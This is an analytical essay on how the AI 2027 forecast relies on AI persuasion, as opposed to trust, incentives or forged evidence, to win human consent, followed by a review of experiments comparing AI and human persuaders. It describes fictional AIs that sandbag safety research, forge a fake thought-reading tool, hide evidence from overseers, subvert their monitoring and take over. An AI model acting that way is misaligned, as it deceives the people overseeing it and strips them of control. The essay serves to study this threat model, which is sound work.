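# How the AI 2027 scenario relies on AI persuasion to explain why humans go along

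## What happens in AI 2027, and who has to say yes?

*AI 2027* is a forecast in story form that follows a fictional American AI company from 2025 to the end of the decade. In the ending its authors found most plausible, AI systems take control of the world and then kill almost everyone. Until the last few months, the AIs use little force and get what they need because people who could refuse them agree, or at least do not object.

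Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published the scenario on April 3, 2025, through the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded. He had worked on the governance team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, where he wrote internal reports on how a race to human-level AI might go. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Lifland, a competitive forecaster, told Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, how the group divided the work. Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined about six months later. Dean handled the forecasts of computing power and security, and Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

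The authors wrote the story one period at a time, asking at each step what would happen next. They repeatedly reached an ending, discarded the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people role-play governments and companies in a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance or AI research.

In a note of November 2025, the authors explained that 2027, the year in the title, was their most likely single year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas). Their median, the year by which they put the chance at one half, was later because their forecast gave some weight to much later dates. Lifland's median for an earlier milestone, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, was 2030. Several newspapers later measured the change in the forecast by comparing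 the old most likely year with newer medians, a mistake that *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly closer.

Lifland also told Filan that on the large matters, including whether the AIs turn out misaligned and how far governments get involved, the authors tried to write what they thought most likely. The details are guesses, each of which they expected to be wrong. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the story's AIs end up with. So the claim to test is that companies and governments would go along with something like this, and it does not matter much whether a committee would split 6–4.

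### The story up to the vote

OpenBrain is the leading American AI company in the story, a stand-in for whichever real company is ahead. It aims to build AIs that speed up AI research, so that each model helps make the next. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of OpenBrain's Agent-2, and by late summer its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. From then on, fear of losing that lead influences nearly every American decision.

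Agent-3 arrives in March 2027 and writes code better than any human. It tends to tell people what they want to hear, but it is not plotting against anyone. From June, the company uses it for strategic advice, including on government relations. The initial reluctance to defer to it fades as its short-term recommendations turn out well.

The trouble starts in September with Agent-4. Each copy is a better AI researcher than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. It holds back on safety research that might expose this and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Agent-3 and the safety team find suspicious signs but no proof. Somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, the public is furious, and the White House sets up the Oversight Committee, a joint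 body of company leaders and government officials. In October 2027 the Committee must decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings at this decision.

### The two endings

In the slowdown ending, the Committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. Researchers, many newly brought in from outside, then question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies, and gather enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is a weaker model that reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 is still misaligned but cannot hide it, and the researchers study it to build Safer-2, which has the goals they intended. Safer-3, in February 2028, is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Safer-4, in April, is a superintelligence, far better than the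 best humans in every field. China's misaligned AI betrays its own government. By 2030 a world government under American control is forming, and humanity is alive and rich.

People in this ending defer to AI almost as much as they do in the other. OpenBrain's chief executive runs most of his decisions past Safer-3, and the President asks it about geopolitics. The safety team cannot verify that Safer-4 is trustworthy, but the company continues anyway because DeepCent is close. Both endings share a passage, nearly word for word except for the AI's name, in which AIs in government manage job losses so skillfully that people are happy to be replaced. AI 2027 has humans go along with AI in both endings, and the happy one depends on the AI having the right goals.

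The race ending begins with the opposite vote, also 6–4. Agent-4 keeps working and designs Agent-5, whose only purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 spreads through the company, the government, the armed forces and the economy. It and its Chinese counterpart design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both countries adopt as part of a peace treaty. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone.

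### Where humans go along in the race ending

At several points in AI 2027, people who could stop an AI let it continue by approving, deferring to it or failing to act. The main instances occur in this order.

| When | Who goes along | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The Oversight Committee, 6–4 | OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 internally, after some quick safety fixes |
| November 2027 | OpenBrain and the Oversight Committee | Agent-5 gets more autonomy in infrastructure, product development, lobbying and military work |
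| From December 2027 | Powerful members of Congress, Cabinet-level officials, military leaders | Agent-5 becomes their daily adviser, and within a few months most senior officials trust it |
| 2028 | OpenBrain, the government and the public | Agent-5 goes on general release and begins to transform the economy |
| 2028 | The American and Chinese governments and militaries | AIs enter the armed forces and run special economic zones with few regulations |
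| 2029 | The American and Chinese governments | Consensus-1 replaces both countries' AIs under a treaty |
| Early 2030 | Human authorities | Consensus-1 expands into areas where people live |

(Lifland, speaking from memory to Filan, put the treaty in 2028. That is the date of the equivalent deal in the slowdown ending.)

Only some of these are decisions in the ordinary sense. The October vote is one, with arguments on both sides. From December, officials gradually come to rely on the AI without deciding to, because they find it a very good assistant and keep talking to it for hours every day. The public has even less say. In November 2027 most Americans favour negotiating with China, which has offered large concessions in return for a pause, but the President continues the race.

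Earlier permissions also make later ones easier to get. The Committee decides in October that things are probably fine, then extends Agent-5's freedom in November. By 2028, the officials who might object have spent months taking Agent-5's advice. A reader who finds the October vote believable may therefore accept the later steps without questioning them much, which is a good reason to examine each one separately.

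### When consent stops mattering

At the time of the vote, OpenBrain's AIs run in datacentres that people can switch off, and they depend on people for electricity, chips and every kind of physical work. This is still broadly true in December 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup by then, but that humans could probably still "pull the plug". Humans also still lead in physical capabilities, including nuclear weapons. Agent-5 cares more about certainty than speed, so it waits and works within the existing political system.

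AI 2027 nevertheless describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their own future. The robot factories do not exist yet at that point, so the most likely reading is that humans still have the means to stop Agent-5 after they lose the will to use them. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations, and it has completely subverted the system that was supposed to monitor it.

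Even so, people spend 2028 giving Agent-5 things it does not have. Generals allow it into the armed forces. The government waives regulations in the economic zones, investors put in trillions of dollars, and workers who have lost their jobs build the factories under its instructions. If enough of them had refused, the robot economy would have come much later or not at all. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million new robots a month. The zones would double in size in about a year even if they were completely cut off from the human economy.

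From around that point the AIs have hard power, the physical means to prevail without anyone's consent. In 2029 everyone in the story knows that the AIs would win a fight. Human leaders carry on, but Kokotajlo and colleagues call this a charade, and Lifland similarly told Filan that humans may technically have to approve things but no longer have much power. The 2029 treaty matters to the two AIs because it spares them a war with each other, but they do not need the permission of 2030. Consensus-1 waits as long as it does because it wants to be as sure as possible of succeeding.

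The plot therefore depends on human consent for roughly a year, from the October 2027 vote to the end of 2028, and on hard power after that. The first five rows of the table are the ones that need a good explanation, because if people would really have refused at those points, the situations in the last two rows would never have come up.

### Persuasion and the other explanations

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through argument, framing, charm or bargaining directed at them. There are at least four other explanations for how a very intelligent machine gets its way, though persuasion is the first that comes to mind. An ordinary visit to a garage illustrates the differences.

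- **Persuasion.** A mechanic talks a customer into buying new tyres that he had not planned to buy.
- **Trust from a track record.** The customer has used the same garage for ten years without regret, so when the mechanic rings to say that the clutch needs replacing, he says yes without asking why. This is deference: he follows the advice because earlier advice proved good, and nobody has to argue him into it.
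- **Incentives.** The customer pays for a repair he can hardly afford because he will lose his job if he cannot drive to work on Monday. The pressure comes from his situation and would be the same if the mechanic said nothing.
- **Usefulness.** The customer does not much like the garage, but it is the only one nearby that can fix his car, and going without would be a daily nuisance. So he keeps going back.
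- **False evidence.** The mechanic shows him a badly worn brake pad that came from another car. Anyone sensible would order new brakes on seeing it, however clumsily the mechanic explained the problem.

These categories overlap in practice. A persuader can remind people of incentives they already have, and false evidence misleads people only if someone presents it. This report counts bargaining as persuasion, as when Agent-5 offers a senator's help in exchange for support. It counts a pressure as an incentive if it exists whether or not an AI mentions it, as when officials fear falling behind China and China really is two months behind.

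Persuasive skill also comes in degrees. A competent human lobbyist has some. A superhuman persuader is clearly better than the best human persuaders under the same conditions. Superpersuasion would go further, allowing an AI to convince almost anyone of almost anything. The authors say they do not depict superpersuasion.

The substitution test shows how much these differences matter. We suppose that, at one turn in the story, the AI has only the persuasive skill of a competent human lobbyist. It keeps its other abilities: it still thinks many times faster than people do, gives better advice than any human expert, and can build a fake tool for reading its own thoughts. We then check whether the turn still makes sense. If it does, that turn does not need superhuman persuasion, although the AI may well be using ordinary persuasion along with its other abilities. If it does not, the story depends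 on an ability that somebody has to show is possible. A mechanic who was bad at talking would fail to sell the tyres, but he would probably still get the clutch and brake jobs.

Passing the test shows only that people's consent does not depend on how well the AI talks. A turn can pass and still be unlikely for another reason, such as real officials being more suspicious or real armies slower to change. AI 2027 claims that its story would hold up with an AI no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist, which implies that the whole race ending passes. The turns differ a good deal in who is deciding and what they have been shown, so each needs to be tested separately.

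## Do the authors say the story needs superhuman persuasion?

No, AI 2027 says that its plot would work without superhuman persuasion, although it also says that Agent-5 is far more persuasive than any human. Both statements come from a box headed "Superpersuasion" in the December 2027 chapter of the race ending, at the point where Agent-5 starts advising members of Congress and Cabinet-level officials.

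### The Superpersuasion box

Kokotajlo and colleagues begin the box by declining to claim superpersuasion, because they expect readers to balk at it. They imagine a sceptic asking whether a machine could really type some text that would make him betray his country, and answer, "Well, maybe!" But they left superpersuasion out of the story because they are not sure that even a superintelligence could do this to a typical person.

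AI 2027 depicts ordinary corporate politics and lobbying, done very well by an AI with some advantages that no human lobbyist has. Agent-5 gives better and faster advice than anyone else, reacts sooner to new developments, and is better at predicting their outcomes. Many important people already believe a plausible story about why they should trust it, and it can produce arguments and evidence for that story at superhuman speed. Those people also have other things on their minds, such as the opposition party, voters, jobs and China.

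AI 2027 says its story "would make sense as-written" if Agent-5 were only as good at "politics, lobbying, strategy, charisma, etc." as a typical corporate lobbyist, though Agent-5 is actually much better than the very best. It says that, if anything, the story underestimates what superhuman persuasion could do, because the story hardly uses such persuasion.

Agent-5's remark about trading favours with a senator is one of the few pieces of lobbying that AI 2027 spells out, and any competent lobbyist could make it. If any part is superhuman, it would be knowing which senator to mention to which official, and when, for hundreds of officials at once.

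The persuasion in AI 2027 looks ordinary because human writers cannot write an argument better than the best one they can think of, so whatever they show an AI saying will look like something a person could have said. This has little to do with how much skill the job would take. Elsewhere, AI 2027 compares guessing the strategy of a very capable AI to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player, and writing an AI's dialogue is hard for the same reason. The reader therefore has to judge the lobbyist claim by what happens in the plot, not by how the lobbying sounds.

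### The AI Box experiment

The words "Well, maybe!" have a footnote about the AI Box experiment, a role-playing game devised by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Two people talk by text. One plays an AI shut inside a computer, and the other plays a gatekeeper who can let it out. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to release it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that the game is meant for people who feel certain that no AI could talk them into letting it out. A gatekeeper who loses has admitted that he would have let the AI out. They find it amazing that anyone loses, since a gatekeeper only has to refuse. They cite the blog of a player called Tuxedage, who described several games played without Yudkowsky. The AI player won some and lost others.

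These games are weak evidence. The footnote doesn't say how many were played, so a success rate can't be calculated from it. Yudkowsky has kept the transcripts of his own games private, so outsiders can't check what persuaded the gatekeepers. The players volunteered, and a gatekeeper who gives in loses only a game. Someone guarding a real AI might be much harder to persuade, or easier after months of boredom.

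It is also evidence about human persuaders, because a person plays the AI. A win shows that a skilled human can sometimes persuade someone who has resolved to refuse. That slightly supports the lobbyist claim but isn't direct evidence about superhuman persuasion, which studies have now begun to measure. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reported a study of 18,978 conversations in which AI systems persuaded people more reliably than expert humans did.

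The game also differs from the decisions in AI 2027. A gatekeeper only has to say no, and no foreign rival is about to release its own AI. The Oversight Committee is supposed to get useful work out of Agent-5 and has a strong reason to want it released.

### Passages that suggest more than a lobbyist

Parts of the scenario describe AI as much more persuasive than the box suggests. In the November 2027 chapter, titled "Superhuman Politicking", Agent-5 is better at internal corporate politics than any group of humans, "and it's not even close". AI 2027 calls Agent-5's case for more freedom "superlatively convincing".

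That last phrase comes from a footnote about forged evidence, including a fake tool for reading the AI's thoughts, so at least some of the persuasion relies on forgery. AI 2027 also says in the same chapter that this was not a particularly difficult persuasion task, since nothing bad had happened after the October vote and China was still close behind.

The December chapter is harder to reconcile with the lobbyist claim. Agent-5 appears on video calls as a charismatic avatar and is "a much more engaging conversation partner than any human". Losing it would feel to its users like working without a laptop and being abandoned by a best friend at the same time. A typical corporate lobbyist is not more engaging than any human, so these sentences could not stay "as-written" if Agent-5 had only a lobbyist's charm. The officials would probably still use it, because the same passage describes it as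 the best employee anyone has ever had, working at 100 times normal speed, but they might not be attached to it as a friend.

By 2028, Agent-5 is winning over people who had good reasons to resist its charm. Those who still suspect it "often mellow out" after long conversations, because it is "so darn lovable and wise". This is probably the passage in the race ending that most clearly requires persuasion beyond a lobbyist's skill. Little in the plot depends on it, though, since the remaining sceptics can by then only repeat their arguments.

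The slowdown ending uses even stronger language. By June 2028, the Chinese AIs are "superhuman at everything, including persuasion", and the Chinese leadership, which did not fully trust them at first, now does. But AI 2027 gives other reasons in the same sentence: the AIs have had time to prove their worth as advisers and have produced mountains of evidence that they are trustworthy. It does not specify how much of the trust comes from persuasion. Earlier that year, Safer-3 could outdo the CIA at mass influence campaigns if it had a nation's resources. In 2029, some people object to asking the AI how humanity should live because it could too easily persuade everyone of its own vision. That would be close to superpersuasion, but it is a fear some characters have and does not happen in the story.

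AI 2027 goes further in an appendix about humans who might use AI to seize power. It suggests that AIs could manipulate public opinion so well that a dictator would not need to fake elections. The authors therefore take very strong persuasion seriously as a possibility, but they say the race ending does not need it.

### The scores for politics

The scenario's website has a chart beside the text that scores the AIs on skills including politics and changes as the reader scrolls. According to one reader, the chart for December 2027 gives Agent-5 about 4.0 for politics and 3.9 for forecasting, both of which count as "wildly superhuman".

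These numbers are the authors' judgements about an imaginary system, and only a rough guide to what they had in mind. Kokotajlo and colleagues also posted the scenario on the LessWrong forum, where one commenter considered a coding score that placed current AI "20% of the way from an amateur to a human pro". The commenter allowed that this might be right, depending on how one defined the scale. Such distances are probably harder to interpret in politics, which has no agreed test for amateurs or professionals.

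One reader's mistake about the politics score fits the authors' claim that they gave Agent-5 an ability the plot barely uses. While arguing about whether Agent-5 could make a chief executive into a dictator, this reader said it was merely superhuman at politics, having gathered that from the story, but withdrew the remark when someone mentioned the chart. The reader explained that the events of the November chapter had seemed fairly mild. Someone who knew the scenario well had therefore seen Agent-5 do nothing that called for a score of 4.0.

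### What Kokotajlo wrote earlier, and a later spin-off

Kokotajlo had been thinking about AI persuasion for years. In a 2020 post called *Persuasion Tools*, he asked whether AI could bring about a takeover through persuasion without being generally intelligent or acting as an agent. In his year-by-year forecast *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), AI-powered propaganda kept getting stronger. AI 2027 continues that forecast. He had meant to take the original all the way to AGI but, as he put it when introducing AI 2027, he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

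Mass propaganda has a much smaller part in the new scenario. By December 2027, people remember warnings about "massive disinformation" as one of several fears that never came true, which makes them less willing to listen to warnings about Agent-5. The main influence now comes from an adviser that officials choose to consult. I think this is a more believable route to power, since people tend to guard against propaganda but rarely against an assistant that has been right all month.

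Kastner later wrote a spin-off in which OpenBrain's chief executive gradually rises to power with Agent-5's help. An earlier draft had a military coup, which he replaced with persuasion. He imagined Agent-5 as superhuman at politics, but tentatively thought that the skill of the best human politicians might be enough if the AI also understood extremely well what everyone involved wanted and knew. Someone else in the discussion added that numbers could make up for a lack of skill, giving the example that a single humanoid robot would need to be vastly superhuman at fighting to defeat the US army, but a million expert robots could probably do it.

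Both suggestions put the required skill at the level of the best human persuaders, well above that of a typical corporate lobbyist. Kastner's story also requires more persuasion than the race ending does, because a chief executive who wants to rule has to overcome rivals who can see what he is doing, while Agent-5 mostly asks people for things they already partly want to give.

### What the lobbyist claim leaves out

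Suppose we take the authors at their word and assume Agent-5 is only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. It would still have a combination of advantages that no corporate lobbyist has ever had. Its 400,000 copies share a memory and work together, and it has read the company's email and internal messages. It is also fast, gives good advice, forecasts well and can forge evidence.

The claim therefore shows, at most, that persuasive skill is not the limiting factor once an AI has all the other abilities. It does not show that a person of ordinary political talent could have done what Agent-5 does, though it can easily give that impression. The narrower point would still be worth knowing, because many people reject takeover stories on the grounds that they could not be talked into anything. But it doesn't answer someone who doubts that an AI could forge a tool that fools every expert,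 or give such good advice on every subject that ministers stop checking it.

Some of the remaining abilities also reduce the need to persuade, because a lobbyist for the only supplier of something the Pentagon badly wants does not need much charisma. Officials in the story are interested in Agent-2 mainly because it can hack, and in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander names cyberwarfare as one of the first AI skills that will matter geopolitically.

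The wording of the claim also makes it unclear how much ability the authors are taking away, because they reduce "strategy" and "politics" along with charisma. In November, Agent-5 has an excellent sense of which evidence would make the Committee "slam the brakes", and it makes sure that such evidence never appears. If this counts as political skill, an Agent-5 with a typical lobbyist's judgement would sometimes guess wrong, and showing a single forgery to the wrong person could end the scheme. If it counts as forecasting, Agent-5 keeps it and loses little more than eloquence and charm.

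The substitution test avoids this problem by lowering only persuasion, which makes it easier to pass than the authors' own version. A turn in the story could pass it but still fail if Agent-5 also lost its political judgement, so a pass does not establish everything the authors claim. I still think the narrower test is better for asking about persuasion, because an AI that knows exactly what to hide is dangerous even if it speaks badly.

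### Five turns in a row

In the race ending, Agent-5 has to persuade people several times in a row. Even if a less persuasive Agent-5 could succeed at each step, it might succeed less often, so the story could make sense at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. Ordinary lobbyists often fail, if only because there is usually another lobbyist on the other side.

The following numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has measured them. Say that there are five turns, as in the first five rows of the earlier table. If an AI with a lobbyist's skill has a 0.8 chance at each, and the turns are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

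0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

If superhuman persuasion raises the chance at each turn to 0.95, the chance of all five is about 77%. A reader would hardly notice the improvement at any single turn, but over five turns it more than doubles the chance of a takeover. On these numbers, the ending depends a good deal on superhuman persuasion, even though no single turn needs it.

This objection to the lobbyist claim is reasonable, but it wrongly assumes that the turns are independent. Fear of China affects nearly all of them. If officials fear losing the race enough to keep Agent-4 running in October, the same fear will probably lead them to give Agent-5 more freedom in November and a place in the armed forces in 2028. Many of the same people also make these decisions, and agreeing to one makes it easier to agree to the next.

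Suppose, in the example, that there is a 75% chance that the race with China is close and frightening, in which case the lobbyist-level AI has a 95% chance of succeeding at each turn. Otherwise, it has only a 35% chance at each. The average chance at any one turn is still 80%, but the chance of succeeding at all five is now about 58%, because nearly all of those successes come from the first case, where each turn is likely to succeed. If the turns all succeeded or failed together, the figure would be 80%.

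The turns can also fail together because they share causes. If the President had accepted China's offer of a pause in November 2027, the strongest argument for every later step would have been much weaker. One proven lie by Agent-5 would have made officials doubt everything else it had told them. But Agent-5 can recover from an occasional refusal. If the Committee turned it down in November, it could ask again in January with better results to show.

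The example also suggests that superhuman persuasion would matter most in the calmer world, where an AI with a lobbyist's skill almost always fails at some point and a much more persuasive AI might change the outcome. In the frightening world, an AI with that skill already succeeds nearly every time, so extra skill adds little. AI 2027 takes place in the frightening world after China steals Agent-2, so the lobbyist claim is more believable for its story than for a takeover in a world where nobody felt hurried.

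## How persuasive have AI systems proved in experiments?

In AI 2027, Agent-5 is far more persuasive than any human. Real AI systems have moved some way toward this. In typed conversations with strangers, they now change opinions more than debate champions and professional fundraisers do. This advantage over humans is recent. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a 2023 analysis in which Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments. They found that AI and human communicators were about equally good at influencing attitudes and behaviour, but that AI was worse at changing what people intended to do.

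### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest test so far, and is the study of 18,978 conversations that Clark reported. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the team ran four experiments on 6,923 people recruited through a website that pays people to take part in research.

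In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a statement about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation with a human or an AI who argued for the statement, and rated it again. Software chose the partner at random, and nobody told the participants which kind they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. A persuader's effect is the difference between its group's average final rating and the control group's, after adjusting for initial ratings.

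The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers also held a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people to find the most persuasive, and hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 fundraising conversations each.

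| Human persuaders | Their average effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI's own effect was therefore about 13 points. No individual human in the first two experiments, which included all the debaters, had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. The AI and the humans also worked under similar conditions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, the human advocate appeared only in a video of 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbot could reply to participants.

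### What a 13-point shift means

A 13-point effect is a difference in average support, not the percentage of people who changed their minds. Suppose four people start at 10, 40, 45 and 85, an average of 45, and a similar control group stays at 45. If the conversation moves each of the four up 13 points, they finish at 23, 53, 58 and 98, an average of 58. The middle two, half the group, have gone from opposing the policy to supporting it. The first person still opposes it, and the last already supported it.

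The same average could also come from one person jumping from 40 to 92 while the other three stay put. So an average effect doesn't show how many people changed sides, and it is even less useful for predicting how a particular official would respond. A small shift is enough to change the side of someone who starts at 45, while an ordinary shift would leave someone who starts at 10 firmly opposed.

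Hackenburg and colleagues separately counted the participants who changed sides. Among those who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

### Why the AI did better

Human debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly.

To close the gap, the researchers first gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed how well each of their past conversations had worked and what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters then used more facts, but their effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. When the researchers then slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

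The slowed AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Participants also found its arguments weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell too, but only about half as much. This suggests that the AI had won mainly by supplying more information, and was no better than a good debater at choosing what to say in 50 words.

An earlier and much larger study had similar results. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They varied the models' size, the instructions, what the AI knew about the participant, and the post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from its main body of text. The *Science* version gives most of the starting points needed to judge the gains.

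| Change to the AI | Gain | Effect before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI | 3.5 points | 8.6 points |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 points | 7.3 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points | 8.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points | 10.6 points |
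| Information about the participant | 0.4 points | 8.5 points |

GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a dialogue than in a single 200-word message, and the larger GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

AI systems instructed to present evidence were more persuasive than those instructed to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values, which surprised people who expected psychological technique to matter most. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion, although part of that could reflect other differences between the conversations.

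Larger models are only modestly more persuasive. If the trend held, a model trained with a thousand times as much computing power would be a little under 5 points more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable gain from size among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. This is some reason to doubt that size alone would make an AI irresistible, but Agent-5 differs from today's models in much more than size, so extrapolating from 2025 models can't settle how persuasive it could be.

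Researchers disagree more about personalisation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. But *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a 900-participant experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which an AI with personal information had 81% higher odds of persuading people than a human without it. That figure combines the effect of being an AI with the effect of having personal information, so it conflicts less with the small gain in the table than it seems to.

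### What persuasion cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims the AIs made, largely with another AI whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and rated 81% accurate. The most persuasive settings produced less accurate claims. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

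The errors were probably a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A more knowledgeable AI might therefore persuade just as well without the errors.

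The errors didn't hurt the persuaders either. In the contest with the debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had made things up. A cabinet minister's staff could help catch a false statistic about hospital waiting lists, but they would have more trouble checking Agent-5's statements about its own motives.

### Votes, signatures and money

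Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, asked about real elections, which came a little closer to measuring decisions than rating opinions on a scale does. Over 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the AI's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. That effect is much smaller than those in the policy experiments, but political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

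The effects were larger elsewhere. In Canada, the share of people who said they would vote for Mark Carney was 8 percentage points higher among those who had talked to an AI favouring him than among those who had talked to one favouring his rival, Pierre Poilievre. The equivalent gap for Poilievre was nearly 10 points, and the gaps in Poland were 6 and 9. When the researchers told the Canadian AI to avoid facts and evidence, the gain in people intending to vote for Poilievre fell from about 7 points to 2.5.

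In Massachusetts, the same team found a shift of more than 10 points on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump years before, but few had thought much about psychedelics. If that explains the difference, an AI will have the most influence on questions that are new to people, and whether to trust a superhuman AI would be a new question for nearly everyone in government.

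In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI spent about seven minutes trying to get people to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Compared with a control group, signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The AI versions that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Of eight strategies in the second experiment, presenting facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

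This is closer to what Agent-5 needs than the opinion results are. People in AI 2027 give way by approving and signing things, and many of them already want to stay ahead of China. An AI good at getting half-willing people to act would be useful there even if it seldom changed anyone's mind. Still, a petition takes only a minute to sign, and the signer loses almost nothing if signing was a mistake.

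In the fourth experiment comparing AI with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised an extra 21 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 7 pence.

### How long the effects last

Most of the persuasive effect fades within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants the policy questions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to tell apart from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

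Some of the persuasive effect lasted for weeks. In the 2025 study of British adults, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, and Vargiu and Nai put the figure for American voters at about a third. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes in moral judgement that lasted two weeks, but only 47 people completed the follow-up.

Persuasion can have a large effect on events even if it fades somewhat. A conversation on the morning of a committee vote could change a member's vote, even if the member later regretted it. Fading matters more for a relationship that has to last through 2028, unless the AI can keep renewing its case.

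### How Agent-5's situation differs

Agent-5 talks to officials for hours a day over several months, while most experiments allowed fifteen minutes with a stranger. The 13-point effect can't be multiplied by the number of days, because a 100-point scale limits how far people can move and hearing the same case a second time probably adds less than the first. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

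Some studies now follow people over repeated conversations with an AI. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) felt closer to the AI and told it more about themselves as the sessions went on, whether or not it was personalised. *Talk2AI* (2026) follows 770 Italian adults through four rounds of persuasive conversations, and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) had people talk to an AI every day for four weeks, about half of them on politics. Growing closeness would help Agent-5, but it doesn't necessarily make people more obedient, and four weeks is short compared with the scenario's timeline.

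Agent-5 would also know its listeners much better. Personalisation produced a small gain in 2025, when the AI knew at most a participant's opinion, a short explanation of it and nine facts such as age and party. Agent-5 has months of conversation with each official. It can also offer to do things for them, while the AIs in these experiments could only supply information.

Agent-5's use of video calls is harder to judge. The AI's advantage over the debaters was speed, and Agent-5 would lose much of that advantage in speech unless it sent a long memo before the call. At an ordinary speaking pace, the AI's average reply of 294 words would take about two minutes to say aloud, and a human adviser in the room could speak just as fast. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that GPT-4o shifted opinions in both directions on a disputed topic in spoken conversations with 616 people, though more successfully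 in one direction. So an AI can persuade by voice, but that experiment compared different instructions to the AI and did not test it against human speakers.

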